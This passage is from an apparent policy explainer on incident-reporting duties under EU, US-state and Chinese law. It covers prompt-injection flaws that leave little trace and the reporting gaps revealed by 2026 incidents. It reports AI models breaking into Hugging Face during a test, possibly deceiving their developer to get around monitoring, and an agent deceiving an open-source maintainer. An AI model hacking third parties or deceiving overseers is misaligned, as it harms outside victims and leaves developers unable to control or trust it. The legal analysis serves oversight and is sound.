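| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers; some open-source organisations | An exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | National response team and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, once the high-risk rules apply | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health or property | National market authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
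| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | A critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier AI developers | A critical safety incident, defined as in California | New York State | 72 hours |
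| China's 2021 vulnerability rules | Makers of network products | A security vulnerability in the product, exploited or not | Industry ministry | 2 days |

The EU's Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay." Developers that sign it have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and between two and 15 days to report other serious incidents.

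China's rules go furthest, and they also restrict the people who find flaws. A researcher may not normally publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. Someone in Shanghai who finds a prompt injection that works on Chinese and American assistants could therefore warn each maker, but probably not CERT/CC. Through early reports, the government also learns of flaws to which most users are still exposed, and a state with its own hackers could misuse that knowledge.

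Finders elsewhere in the table have no general duty to report to the state, although those in Belgium and Portugal must report to keep their protection from prosecution. Finders may also report voluntarily. The Cyber Resilience Act lets anyone notify a national response team of a vulnerability, and California's office must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public.

### Flaws that nobody has exploited yet

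The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require the developer to report the researcher's test, because she isn't a malicious actor and used her own account. Even if the developer fixes the flaw slowly or not at all, it doesn't have to tell European regulators until criminals start exploiting the flaw. A reasonable argument for this limit is that regulators would otherwise receive thousands of reports of minor bugs, and their collection of unfixed flaws would be even more attractive to thieves.

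The limit works badly for prompt injection, though, because an attack may leave little trace. The assistant reads a document and contacts a web address, as it also does in normal use. A company that keeps poor records may never become aware of the exploitation, in which case the 24 hours never begin. Lawmakers could require companies to keep enough records to recognise such an attack after a credible report.

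### Tests that harm a third party

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis by the Institute for Law and AI, concludes that new state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test, although many people assumed they did. The laws in California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) recognise the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage.

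The fourth applies only if an incident meets three conditions. The model must have used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI's models may have deceived the company, though the models may also just have used every means available. The second condition is arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking on set tasks. Arnold and Llerena find the last condition the hardest to meet, because the break-in caused limited financial loss and no injuries.

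The other incidents of 2026 fit the laws even less well. The agent in AISI's test deceived an open-source maintainer, but the laws cover only deception of the model's developer. Nothing published suggests that the models in Irregular's tests deceived anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI. AISI and Irregular are not frontier developers, so the laws wouldn't require them to report.

European law might be slightly better. A break-in at another company could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice, which would give a signatory five days to report it. However, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release, and one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of the manufacturer's own product, which may be unaffected when its model attacks a third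 party.

Arnold and Llerena propose several remedies:

- **A lower threshold.** Developers would report events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety or security, even if nobody was hurt.
- **Unreleased models.** The duty would apply to models a company uses only internally, since these are often its most capable and least restricted.
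- **More detail.** Current laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Agencies would get the power to specify the contents of reports and to investigate.
- **Lower costs.** Companies could send a brief notice first and a full account later, report many events at regular intervals, and in some cases combine or anonymise them.
- **Wider sharing.** States would pass reports to federal agencies and allied governments, and governments could warn companies at risk.

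The lower threshold is the most valuable of these because it removes the need to prove deception before anyone has investigated. A duty to report anything "unexpected" could produce many trivial reports, so agencies would need the power to narrow it, which Arnold and Llerena also recommend. They worry that companies will test less if testing creates duties, and suggest minimum requirements for risk assessments.

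Their timetable would allow slower reporting for events like the Hugging Face attack, so that companies can concentrate on containing the damage. A regulator can wait for a full account, but people whose credentials were stolen need to know quickly. The remedies don't require the developer to warn victims directly. A law that allowed a slow report to the state should set a separate deadline of a day or two for that warning.

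### Firms that have promised confidentiality

The reporting laws require the developer or manufacturer to report, so a red-teaming firm usually has no duty to do so. Suppose a firm testing a bank's chatbot finds signs that criminals are already exploiting a flaw in a document-reading program the bank bought from a supplier. The supplier must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about the attacks. If the bank doesn't tell the supplier and the contract forbids the firm to, the 24 hours don't begin unless the supplier finds out another way.

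Permission to use a public reporting channel doesn't by itself release a tester from a promise of confidentiality. California's SB 53 protects only whistleblowers who are the developer's own employees and deal with serious risks, not the staff of an outside firm. Arnold and Llerena would like outside auditors to help establish the facts after an incident. Lawmakers who take up that idea should also make any contract term that stops a tester from reporting to a regulator unenforceable.

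Until then, the firm has to settle the matter before it signs the contract. It can ask for a clause that lets it warn the supplier, a coordinator or a regulator if the bank hasn't done so within, say, 24 hours of hearing about active exploitation. The clause can limit the warning to what the recipient needs and keep the bank's name out of it, which protects most of what the bank wanted to keep confidential.
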